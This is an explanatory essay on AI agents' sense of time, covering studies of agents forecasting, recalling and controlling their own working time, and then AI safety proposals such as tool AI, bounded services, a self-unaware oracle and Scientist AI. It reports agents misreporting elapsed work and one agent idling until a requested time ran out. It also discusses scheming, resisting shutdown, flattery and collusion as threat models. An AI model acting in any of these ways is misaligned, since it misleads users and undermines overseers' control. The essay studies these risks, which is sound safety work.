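### Why the model doesn't contain the answer

As with shorter answers, the prompt doesn't show how fast the model is running. Companies now offer the same model at different speeds, as Garikaparthi points out, and an agent's tools add further delays.

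How long an agent works also depends on its harness and settings. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an August 2026 forum post from the MATS research training programme, describes a trial on ProgramBench, a set of tasks in which an agent rebuilds a program without its source code. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 worked for 85 minutes on average in the harness Claude Code. GPT-5.5 worked for 17.5 minutes in OpenAI's harness Codex, although the two models write at similar speeds and passed similar shares of the tests. The post attributes the gap to harness and effort. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex. Even if an agent learned its usual working time in one harness, its estimates could be badly wrong in another.

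### Forecasting jobs that take seconds

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 short tasks, from printing "hello world" to writing a regular-expression engine, and asked each model beforehand how many seconds it would need. Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer, using 26 pairs chosen to make the comparison hard. In 11 of these pairs, called counter-intuitive, the task labelled harder was quicker.

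| Model | Median forecast ÷ actual time | Correlation with actual time | Hard pairs right | Counter-intuitive pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 | 46% | 2 of 11 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 | 58% | 6 of 11 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 | 46% | 5 of 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 54% | 5 of 11 |

The finding in the paper's summary, that forecasts are 4 to 7 times too long, applies only to the two OpenAI models. The two small models, which ran on local chips, typically guessed too low, and their guesses had no significant relationship to the actual times.

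GPT-5's forecasts became more accurate when it reasoned for longer, but only because the work then took longer, which brought the actual time closer to its guess. Its median overestimate fell from 7.78 times at minimal effort to 3.78 times at high effort. Qwen3-8B also failed to account for the time its reasoning added, but its forecasts were too low. With its reasoning mode switched on, it wrote three to five times as many tokens, and its forecasts fell further below the actual times.

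GPT-5's score of 2 out of 11 suggests that it judges time by how hard a task sounds. For example, the beginner's exercise FizzBuzz, labelled "easy", took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, labelled "trivial", took 20.3. A model guessing at random would score 2 or fewer about 3% of the time, but Garikaparthi tested four models, and the chance that at least one of four random guessers would score that low is about 12%. Several pairs were also too close to order reliably, such as 8.3 seconds against 8.4.

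The models almost always picked the longer task in randomly chosen pairs, where one task often took two to four times as long as the other. That may be accurate enough for an agent deciding which of two jobs to start first.

Garikaparthi also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six multi-step jobs, such as building a web page or debugging a project. GPT-5 finished each in 41 to 75 seconds, after forecasting 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o succeeded at only two of the six. Four of its runs lasted about ten minutes, and its forecasts for those were 0.4 to 2 times the actual time, which are smaller errors than the 5 to 10 times the paper describes overall. Six jobs are too few to establish a typical error for either model.

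### Forecasting jobs that take minutes or hours

The forum post extended the question to 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including software projects, office work and research. Anthropic's Fable 5 in Claude Code predicted that its work would take about 3 times as long as it did, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex about 7 times as long. For successful runs alone, the ratios were 3.1 for Fable 5 (124 tasks) and 9.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol (136 tasks).

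On ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to guess that their work would take about an hour and a half, whatever the program. Opus's work happened to take about that long, so its forecasts came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time on 64% of tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5. This gap is therefore not evidence that Opus is better at forecasting.

One way to separate luck from skill is to measure how much forecasts grow as jobs get longer. On logarithmic scales, a slope of 1 means that forecasts grow in proportion to job length, and a slope of 0 means that every job gets the same forecast. Opus's slope was 0.24 and GPT-5.5's was 0.19, so when a job took ten times as long, Opus's forecast was only about 1.7 times as long and GPT-5.5's about 1.5 times.

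In *AgentTime*, the paper that followed the post in October, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) repeated the test on a revised set of 222 tasks. They asked for the forecast in one session and timed the work in another, with no time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Average overestimate | Typical miss, in either direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 0.89 |
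| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.4 times | 2.9 times | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 times | 3.8 times | 0.89 |

Forecasts were still too long on average, but by less than in the post, and they were no longer about the same for every task. The newer models may be better at forecasting, but the tasks also varied far more than ProgramBench's. It is easier to see that a research project will take longer than an exam question than to tell which of two programs will take longer.

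The slope of the forecasts matters for dividing time among jobs, and the overestimate matters for telling a user how long the work will take. Suppose a manager agent has an hour to divide among three helpers whose jobs need 10, 20 and 30 minutes. If it forecasts 30, 60 and 90 minutes, it can still divide the hour correctly because the proportions are right, but it would wrongly tell the user that the whole job needs three hours. If it forecasts 90 minutes for each job, it would give each helper 20 minutes, and the third would run out of time.

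The models don't simply repeat how long the job would take a person. In an earlier study for the same project, Fable 5's estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself. For rebuilding the Lua compiler LuaJIT, it estimated 8 hours for itself and 4,000 for the professional. On short tasks, though, its estimates for itself were no shorter than those for people, and the worst overestimates in the post were also on short tasks.

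### Too many minutes, too few tokens

A commenter on the post pointed out that its main finding wasn't new, because Garikaparthi had already measured overestimates of a similar size. The commenter also named two related papers, the TicToc study of stale information and the work behind the token-time hypothesis. The reply was that the new study used much longer tasks and real coding harnesses, and that a more recent paper on budgets had reached the opposite conclusion.

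*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five models working on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse business. It then replayed each recording one turn at a time and asked the same model how much more it would use before finishing, measured in tokens for the first three tasks and in money, storage and simulated weeks for the warehouse. The model was given its usage so far and a cap, and could either estimate a range or answer that finishing within the cap was impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, estimates were more often too low than too high.

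In a pilot on two of the tasks, Lin and colleagues also asked for estimates before the first action, and the models again guessed too low, so the difference doesn't seem to come from asking in the middle of the job. The cap may have contributed, because a model that expects to finish has to guess below the cap, and that guess will be too low if the run goes past the cap.

The unit probably matters more. To convert tokens into minutes, a model has to divide by its writing speed, and it can be wrong about both numbers. Suppose a job takes 30,000 tokens at 80 tokens a second, or about 6 minutes. A model that expects 20,000 tokens at 20 a second will forecast about 17 minutes, nearly three times the actual time, even though it underestimated the tokens by a third. The post reports that agents tend to underestimate their own speed, which fits this explanation, but none of these studies asked the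 same agent for both a token estimate and a time estimate on the same job.

Underestimates can also waste tokens on runs that will fail. On runs that eventually failed, the models in Lin and colleagues' study still predicted they would succeed more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping each run at the first answer of "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

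### Looking back at a finished job

Models are no better at estimating how long a short answer took than at predicting how long it will take. Garikaparthi found that GPT-4o guessed 42 seconds, on average, for answers that had taken 8. Those models had no timestamps, but a coding agent's session contains many. Test programs print how many seconds they ran, and file listings show when each file last changed, so an agent can often use subtraction to work out how long its work took.

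Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested how much agents rely on such clues. They asked the three agents how long 23 finished jobs had taken, under five conditions.

| What the agent had | Result |
|---|---|
| The finished session and a tool giving the elapsed time | Almost exact |
| The finished session and its ordinary tools | Close to the actual time |
| The finished session without tools | Little change |
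| A copy of the transcript, without the harness or tools | Little change |
| The same copy without timestamps or other time clues | Sol typically wrong by a factor of 5.4, Fable and Astra by about 2.6 |

The August post reported a clear decline as early as the fourth step, but in the later tests the decline came only at the last step, when the time clues were removed. That step also removed the models' hidden reasoning, so part of the decline may have come from losing a record of the work. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from exam questions. Excluding those questions, the three agents were wrong by factors of only 1.4 to 2.0, so something else in the transcript still helped them.

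An agent could estimate its running time from the length of its transcript, though this would give usable estimates in Claude Code and poor ones in Codex. In an earlier study of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events in a transcript had a correlation of 0.91 with running time in Claude Code, slightly higher than the 0.86 for the agents' own estimates after the run. In Codex, the correlation for transcript length was only 0.52. On a logarithmic scale, length therefore accounted for about 83% of the variation in running time in Claude Code and 27% in Codex.

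Agents without a clock may also rely on each other's time estimates. The post describes AI Village, a project where several agents share a computer environment. One agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 had passed, a second confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it.

Recall is the easiest of the three abilities to supply from outside, because the harness can time the job just as ordinary software could time Husk's mile.

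### Working for as long as the user asked

Control over working time is harder to provide than a clock, because an agent with a perfect clock can still fail to check it or stop early. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work for "a full" number of minutes or hours on each of their 222 tasks. Each task had three requested durations, and the longest was typically 16 times the shortest. The agents could check the time throughout.

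| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical miss | Increase in running time for a request 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86 times | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77 times | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18 times | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, except on open-ended work, where it followed the request much more closely. When the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, Astra still followed the requests far more closely, so the difference comes mainly from the models. Each agent attempted each request only once, and every request used the same wording, so the figures for individual tasks are less certain than the overall pattern.

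Astra was good at working for the requested time, but its forecasts of how long its own work would take were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9. Both can be true because working *for* two hours requires much less self-knowledge than finishing *within* two hours. An agent told to work for two hours can do one piece of work after another and check the clock in between. With a hard deadline, it has to judge before each piece whether there is enough time to complete it.

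Checking the clock between steps works badly when the steps are long. In one comparison through another provider, Astra's steps took a median of 25 seconds, a third of a 75-second request, while the 5% margin allowed less than 4 seconds on either side. In a more extreme case, a chemistry question with a 75-second request, Fable thought for ten minutes before checking the clock, then counted the 75 seconds from that reading and answered after 15 minutes.

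Ending on time also doesn't mean the agent used the time. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 of Astra's on-time runs on practical tasks. In 11 it was still working near the end, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then told the computer to sleep until the time was up. Requesting the longest time instead of the shortest left the score unchanged on nearly two thirds of tasks and raised it on only about a quarter. On one office task, though, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. A user who asks for two hours of work presumably wants a better result, so an agent that has nothing useful left to do should report back instead of sleeping.

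### What has to come from feedback

The researchers suspect that models learn to follow such requests when reinforcement learning rewards them for it, but they didn't test this. *Timely Machine* (2026) offers some support. When it trained models with time budgets, reinforcement learning produced notably more on-time answers than learning from examples alone. Reinforcement learning without time limits didn't teach a comparable strategy. Controlling how long a task takes therefore seems to require both a clock and training in how to use it.

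To forecast how long its work will take, an agent needs feedback about its own past work, which it can't get in advance from a clock, and a single correction is not enough. After Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off one of its estimates had been, its average overestimate was 2.3 times on new tasks, compared with 13.2 times on the earlier ones. But the two sets of tasks differed, and individual forecasts were still wrong by factors of 2 to 4.

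Lin and colleagues trained a small model to estimate its remaining tokens in the box-pushing puzzles. Worked examples raised its accuracy at judging whether it could finish within the cap from 25.5% to about 90%, which they take as a sign that it had mostly lacked the right answer format. Estimating the number of remaining tokens was harder, and even after reinforcement learning only 47% of its ranges contained the true figure, up from 10.5%. In three tests of whether such training carried over to another task, models kept 17% to 36% of their score on the original task.

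The harness can do some of this learning instead. Garikaparthi advises developers to record how long each type of job takes and use those records instead of the model's estimates. The harness could also use the records to correct the estimates. Sol's forecasts are about three times too long on average, so the harness could divide each one by three. If Sol's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is consistent with 83% of its forecasts being too high, this would reduce its typical error from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6.

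A record kept on the current servers can also reflect changes in speed, whereas a model trained on last year's running times would keep forecasting for last year's hardware. The record is least useful for a job unlike any the agent has done before, because the agent still has to judge how much work the job involves, and the record can only help convert that judgement into minutes.

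## Proposals for AI systems with no sense of their own place in time

A coding agent would be more useful if it could forecast its own work, which requires some representation of itself as working through time. Some AI safety proposals deliberately remove parts of that representation. They are meant to guard against a system that resists shutdown, or that behaves well while people are checking it so that it can pursue something else later. Such a system would be planning for a future it expects to be part of.

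### The argument in steps

The case for leaving out the temporal self-model goes roughly as follows:

1. To plan for its own future, a system has to represent itself as something that will still exist then.
2. If designers leave that representation out, the system can't make such plans.
3. Resisting shutdown and gathering power for later both depend on such plans.
4. Leaving the representation out therefore makes a system safer.

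Step 1 is close to true by definition, but it doesn't cover plans for a future without oneself. Someone who expects to die next week can still write a will that controls what happens to a house for decades. Similarly, a system could choose today's answer for its effect in 2040 without representing itself as running in 2040. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that the "self" an AI preserves could be a set of goals rather than one running copy. Designers would therefore have to keep out long-run goals as well as the self-model.

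Step 2 assumes that the system won't develop the representation on its own. Networks often learn things that nobody asked for. For example, the recurrent agents in the simulated kitchen tracked the cooking time even though they could have just kept trying the oven. A system trained on a lot of text about AI might learn to identify itself if that improved its predictions.

Step 3 is too strong, because some self-preserving behaviour involves no plan. Bacteria, for example, become resistant to antibiotics without representing the future. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that leaving out the self-model closes one route to dangerous behaviour, but not others.

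### Tools that report instead of acting

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) compared two kinds of program, tools and agents. Both use an existing set of data to work out which action would score highest on some measure. A tool displays the result for a person to consider, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

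Karnofsky proposes programs that neither act nor maximise an overall goal. His argument doesn't depend on what information the program has about time, and a tool in his sense can use a lot of it. Google Maps, for example, takes likely traffic into account, so its best route at 8 a.m. may differ from its best route at midnight. It needs to represent the time of day for this, but not how long it has been running or will continue to run.

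Karnofsky considered the objection that a tool may have to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He replied that a tool can treat its data as fixed and tell people what else would be worth collecting. He also suggested that a tool could help improve itself, provided the process stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool. Ordinary software could count the rounds.

The best-known reply is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that people will replace tools with agents for two reasons. The first is speed. Suppose a job takes 100 actions, and for each one the AI needs 5 seconds to choose and a person needs 20 seconds to approve. The job takes 2,500 seconds. An infinitely fast AI would reduce that only to 2,000, while removing the person would reduce it to 500.

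Branwen's other reason is that acting makes a system better at answering questions. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to compute will often learn more from the same resources. Given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, the best agent should also never do worse than the best tool, because it can decline to act.

That last step holds only for one fixed way of scoring, as does the rule that knowing the time can't lower the best attainable score. If the score leaves out the harm an agent might do, the agent with the higher score can still be the worse choice. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to remain.

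There seems to be real pressure to build AI systems that act, given how many companies now sell coding agents. But an agent can act without representing itself as continuing over time. For example, when a fast model and a slow one played games together, the software decided how long each could compute.

### Services that finish

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes getting general abilities from many separate AI services, each with a bounded task, instead of from one agent that pursues long-run goals across every kind of work. A translation service, for example, receives a document, returns the translation and is done. Because a service is allowed to act within its task, the proposal also answers part of Branwen's objection.

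An AI service can still need the current date or time. For example, one that books trains needs today's date, but it doesn't need to forecast its own activities next month.

Long jobs are harder to fit into this scheme. Running a factory for a year could become 365 daily jobs, each starting from a written record of the previous day. The record and the scheduler would carry the plan from one day to the next. An advantage is that people can read a written record much more easily than the inside of a network. But the whole arrangement still persists for a year, even though no service in it lasts more than a day. Bengio and his co-authors also discuss limiting systems to narrow tasks, and they warn that several narrow systems could collude.

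### An oracle with no "me"

Steven Byrnes's 2019 post *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* comes closest to removing a system's sense of its own place in time. Byrnes proposed an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose model of the world gives no special status to the oracle itself. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project was using that computer, but it wouldn't conclude that the project was "me". While it was organising its knowledge of anthropology, its model wouldn't record that it was currently doing so.

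Such an oracle could still have detailed knowledge of the world, including its likely future. To look for a cancer treatment, people would ask it for the most likely scenario in which someone finds a cure within the next ten years, and then test the treatment described in that scenario.

To interpret "the next ten years", an oracle has to know the current date, just as the professor had to know it was noon to realise that the meeting was starting. The phrase covered different years in 2019 than it does in 2026, so an oracle with no "now" can't tell which years the user means. Ordinary software can fix this by replacing the phrase with a start date and an end date before the oracle receives the question. Another of Byrnes's sample questions avoids the problem because it begins with "In 2030".

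Byrnes also allowed a series of questions without resetting the oracle between them. After the cure became famous, the oracle would read about an oracle in Mexico and model it from the outside, like any other machine. If someone then asked about Alzheimer's disease, it might predict that the scientists in Mexico would consult their oracle, so its answer would depend on its guess about that oracle's answer. Byrnes suggested asking instead for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle.

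He called the post preliminary brainstorming and withdrew two of his examples. He first wrote that any program that takes an input, computes a fixed function and returns an output lacks self-awareness in his sense, but then decided this was wrong. He also withdrew a claim about an idealised predictor that searches through all possible programs, because the program it selects might model itself.

A commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe but doubted that anyone knew how to build one, since a predictor often does better if it models its own effect on the world. One of Byrnes's examples was a future descendant of GPT-2, an early language model. Today's chatbots are such descendants, and they describe themselves as AI models. But because developers train and instruct them to do this, their self-descriptions don't settle whether learning to predict text is enough to produce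 a self-model.

Another commenter pointed to evolution, which preserves and spreads things without any awareness. In reply, Byrnes distinguished three cases: a system may preserve itself by chance, may do so more often after it has worked before, or may do so through foresight. He put his oracle in the first case and bacteria in the second.

Selection outside the system can still shape how such systems behave. Suppose a company runs 100 oracles and each year shuts down the ten that users like least. If users like flattery, the surviving oracles will tend to flatter, although none of them represents the possibility of being shut down. The company's yearly review produces behavior that an agent would arrive at through memory and foresight. So how people choose among systems matters as much as what each system represents.

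### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, proposed in 2025 by a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, limits both memory and goals. One part, a model of the world, generates possible explanations of the data, and a second part uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio imagines machines that "have no self, no goal for themselves".

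The 2025 paper proposes removing persistence because the lasting state an agent needs to track its goals can also hold what it has learned about itself and its situation. Scientist AI would start afresh on every question. Its output would depend only on the current question, so asking the same question twice would give the same result.

This removes the memory of earlier questions, but the parameters learned in training persist. A goal stored in them would be present every time the system ran, even if the system remembered nothing from earlier runs. The proposal addresses this separately, by training the system to explain fixed data and never rewarding it for what happens in the world.

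People could also add memory back to such a system. Bengio and colleagues themselves point out that if software repeatedly queried the system about what an agent would do to reach some goal, carried out the answer and included the results in the next query, the software and the system together would be an agent.

Without that loop, the system could still do a lot of scientific work, such as proposing competing explanations for some data and suggesting the experiment most likely to tell them apart. People would run the experiment and add the results to the data. The research might take ten years, but the scientists would continue it from their records, so the system wouldn't need to remember the previous round. It could also check the actions that other AI systems propose.

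### From ignorance to having no stake

A later version of the proposal relies less on the system's ignorance of itself. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) allow the predictor to forecast the effects of its own published answers. They call the predictor "disinterested" because its training gives it no stake in those effects.

A forecaster sometimes needs this ability. Suppose customers will panic if a bank's published risk of collapse is above 50%. The real risk is 90% if they panic and 5% if they don't. A forecast of either 5% or 90% would be correct once published, so a predictor with a preference about the bank could choose either one without losing accuracy.

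The 2025 paper would avoid this by asking the predictor what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. This gives a single forecast, but the forecast may be wrong once people read it. The 2026 paper proposes that the predictor estimate what would follow from publishing each figure, and that separate software choose which figure to publish, using explicit rules that people can inspect. The predictor would represent some of its own effects on the future but would not choose between the possible outcomes.

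The training records include dates, but none of them indicates when the predictor is running. Most text enters the data as a claim, with its source and the date it was made. The predictor can learn that a doctor recommended a treatment in 1950 without taking the recommendation as true.

To keep the predictor from developing a stake in the effects of its answers, the training must be "consequence-invariant", which means that nobody rewards or selects a version of the predictor for those effects. This rules out the yearly review that produced flattering oracles. The predictor still starts afresh, but Bengio and colleagues now describe this as an additional protection against strategies that need memory, and the safety argument depends mostly on the training.

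The argument assumes that serious harm takes coordinated action over time. A predictor that helped a dangerous plan along would have to understate the risk again and again, in ways that fitted together. The paper claims that few possible predictors would do this, and that the training has no reason to favour them. It groups predictors by how well they do on the training objective and proves a limit of the form

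$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

Those numbers are only an illustration, and the main dispute is over the real ones. If twenty understated risks were independent accidents, they would almost never occur together. But one hidden process inside the network could produce all twenty, with no memory linking them. The paper accepts that such a process is conceivable but argues that it would be rare and would make the predictions less accurate. So the proof applies only to real systems whose training meets its assumptions.

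The method is also unfinished. The paper sets out what converting ordinary text into dated claims must achieve but doesn't provide a complete procedure. Its safety result covers a single predictor, not misuse or agents that people build around the predictor. Bengio's non-profit organisation, LawZero, is developing the system. Canada is putting 150 million Canadian dollars into the project and Germany has announced 100 million euros, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

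### Knowing the date without planning for one's own future

A capable predictor may work out the date even if nobody supplies it. Questions often mention recent events, and a model can make a rough guess from its training cutoff. The 2025 paper raises a similar worry, that a hidden agent could piece together its situation from clues in the question. As safeguards, it suggests not mentioning the AI in the question or telling the AI to assume it is cut off from the world.

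Developers could go further and train a model only on text from before 2000. This would make its guesses about the present much worse, but it would also make the model nearly useless for many of the jobs these proposals are meant for. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch, with Scientist AI estimating the consequences. If the patch fixes a weakness found last week, Scientist AI needs information from last week.

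Hiding the date matters less if a system can represent time without being concerned for its own future, and ordinary software suggests that it can. A climate simulation can cover the years to 2100 without representing the computer it runs on or whether anyone will run it again tomorrow. An agent could also try to keep itself running without knowing the year. Still, knowing the date could let a system behave differently in testing than in use, which is a reason not to supply it where the task doesn't need it.

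### How long is a long-run goal?

Removing long-run goals requires a limit on how far ahead a goal may reach, and calendar time may be the wrong way to measure it. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether a model might behave well in training to gain power afterwards. Such a model would have a "beyond-episode goal", meaning that it cares about what happens after the episode, which he defines as the span of time over which training actively pushes the model to get good results.

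Carlsmith sees no reason to assume that a model will measure this span in days or hours by default. It might instead count steps in a simulation, tokens in a conversation, or single passes through its network. None of these corresponds to a fixed amount of calendar time, because training can pause and users can take as long as they like to reply.

Removing a model's clock doesn't shorten the time horizon of its goals. An agent that values a reward 10,000 steps ahead can pursue it without ever learning the date. An accurate clock also doesn't guarantee long-term goals, since an agent that has one may care only about its next answer.

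The episode in Carlsmith's sense can also be longer than the one researchers run. For example, partial-episode bootstrapping pushes a robot to prepare for steps beyond the time limit of its training episodes. Developers who want systems with short-run goals have to check both what the learning rule rewards and when the software stops each attempt.

### Deadlines, permissions and orders to stop

Another argument for giving agents more information about time is safety. People often control an agent by setting time limits on its actions, and the agent can't respect a limit it can't track.

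| Instruction | Information needed | What can supply or enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop now." | None about time | The harness can halt the agent |
| "Stop at 5 p.m." | The current time | A timer in the harness |
| "Cancel the order if I don't confirm within two days." | Elapsed time | A scheduler |
| "You may edit the database until 5 p.m." | The current time | The database can refuse later edits |
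| "Don't start anything you can't finish by 5 p.m." | The current time and the duration of the agent's own work | A clock, plus a forecast by the agent or records of similar jobs |

For most of these, software outside the model is the safer choice, because it works even if the model ignores the limit. The last one is different because enforcing the limit can interrupt a job partway through. Suppose an agent starts reorganising the database at 4:50 p.m. and the work takes half an hour. If the database rejects all edits from 5 p.m., it enforces the permission but may be left half reorganised. Avoiding this requires an estimate of the job's length before it starts, and coding agents' own estimates are often far off.

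Whether it is safe to tell an agent how long it has left depends on its goals, and the information could make a badly designed agent more dangerous. The 2025 Scientist AI paper notes that an AI that wants to preserve itself, and knows that a new version will replace it, may have a reason to act against people before that happens, even if it isn't sure of succeeding. An agent with no such goal could use the same information to finish its work and hand it over.

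Scientist AI offers one way to divide the work. Software around the predictor could read the clock and ask how likely it is that a job of this kind, started at 4:50, will damage the database. The predictor would need records of similar jobs but no sense that the present moment is 4:50. In the 2026 design, the software blocks an action if it raises the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), by more than a set amount. If the chance of damage is 60% when the agent starts now and 1% when it doesn't, the increase is

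$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 5.0$$

With a limit of 1, the software would block the job, and the agent could try again in the morning.
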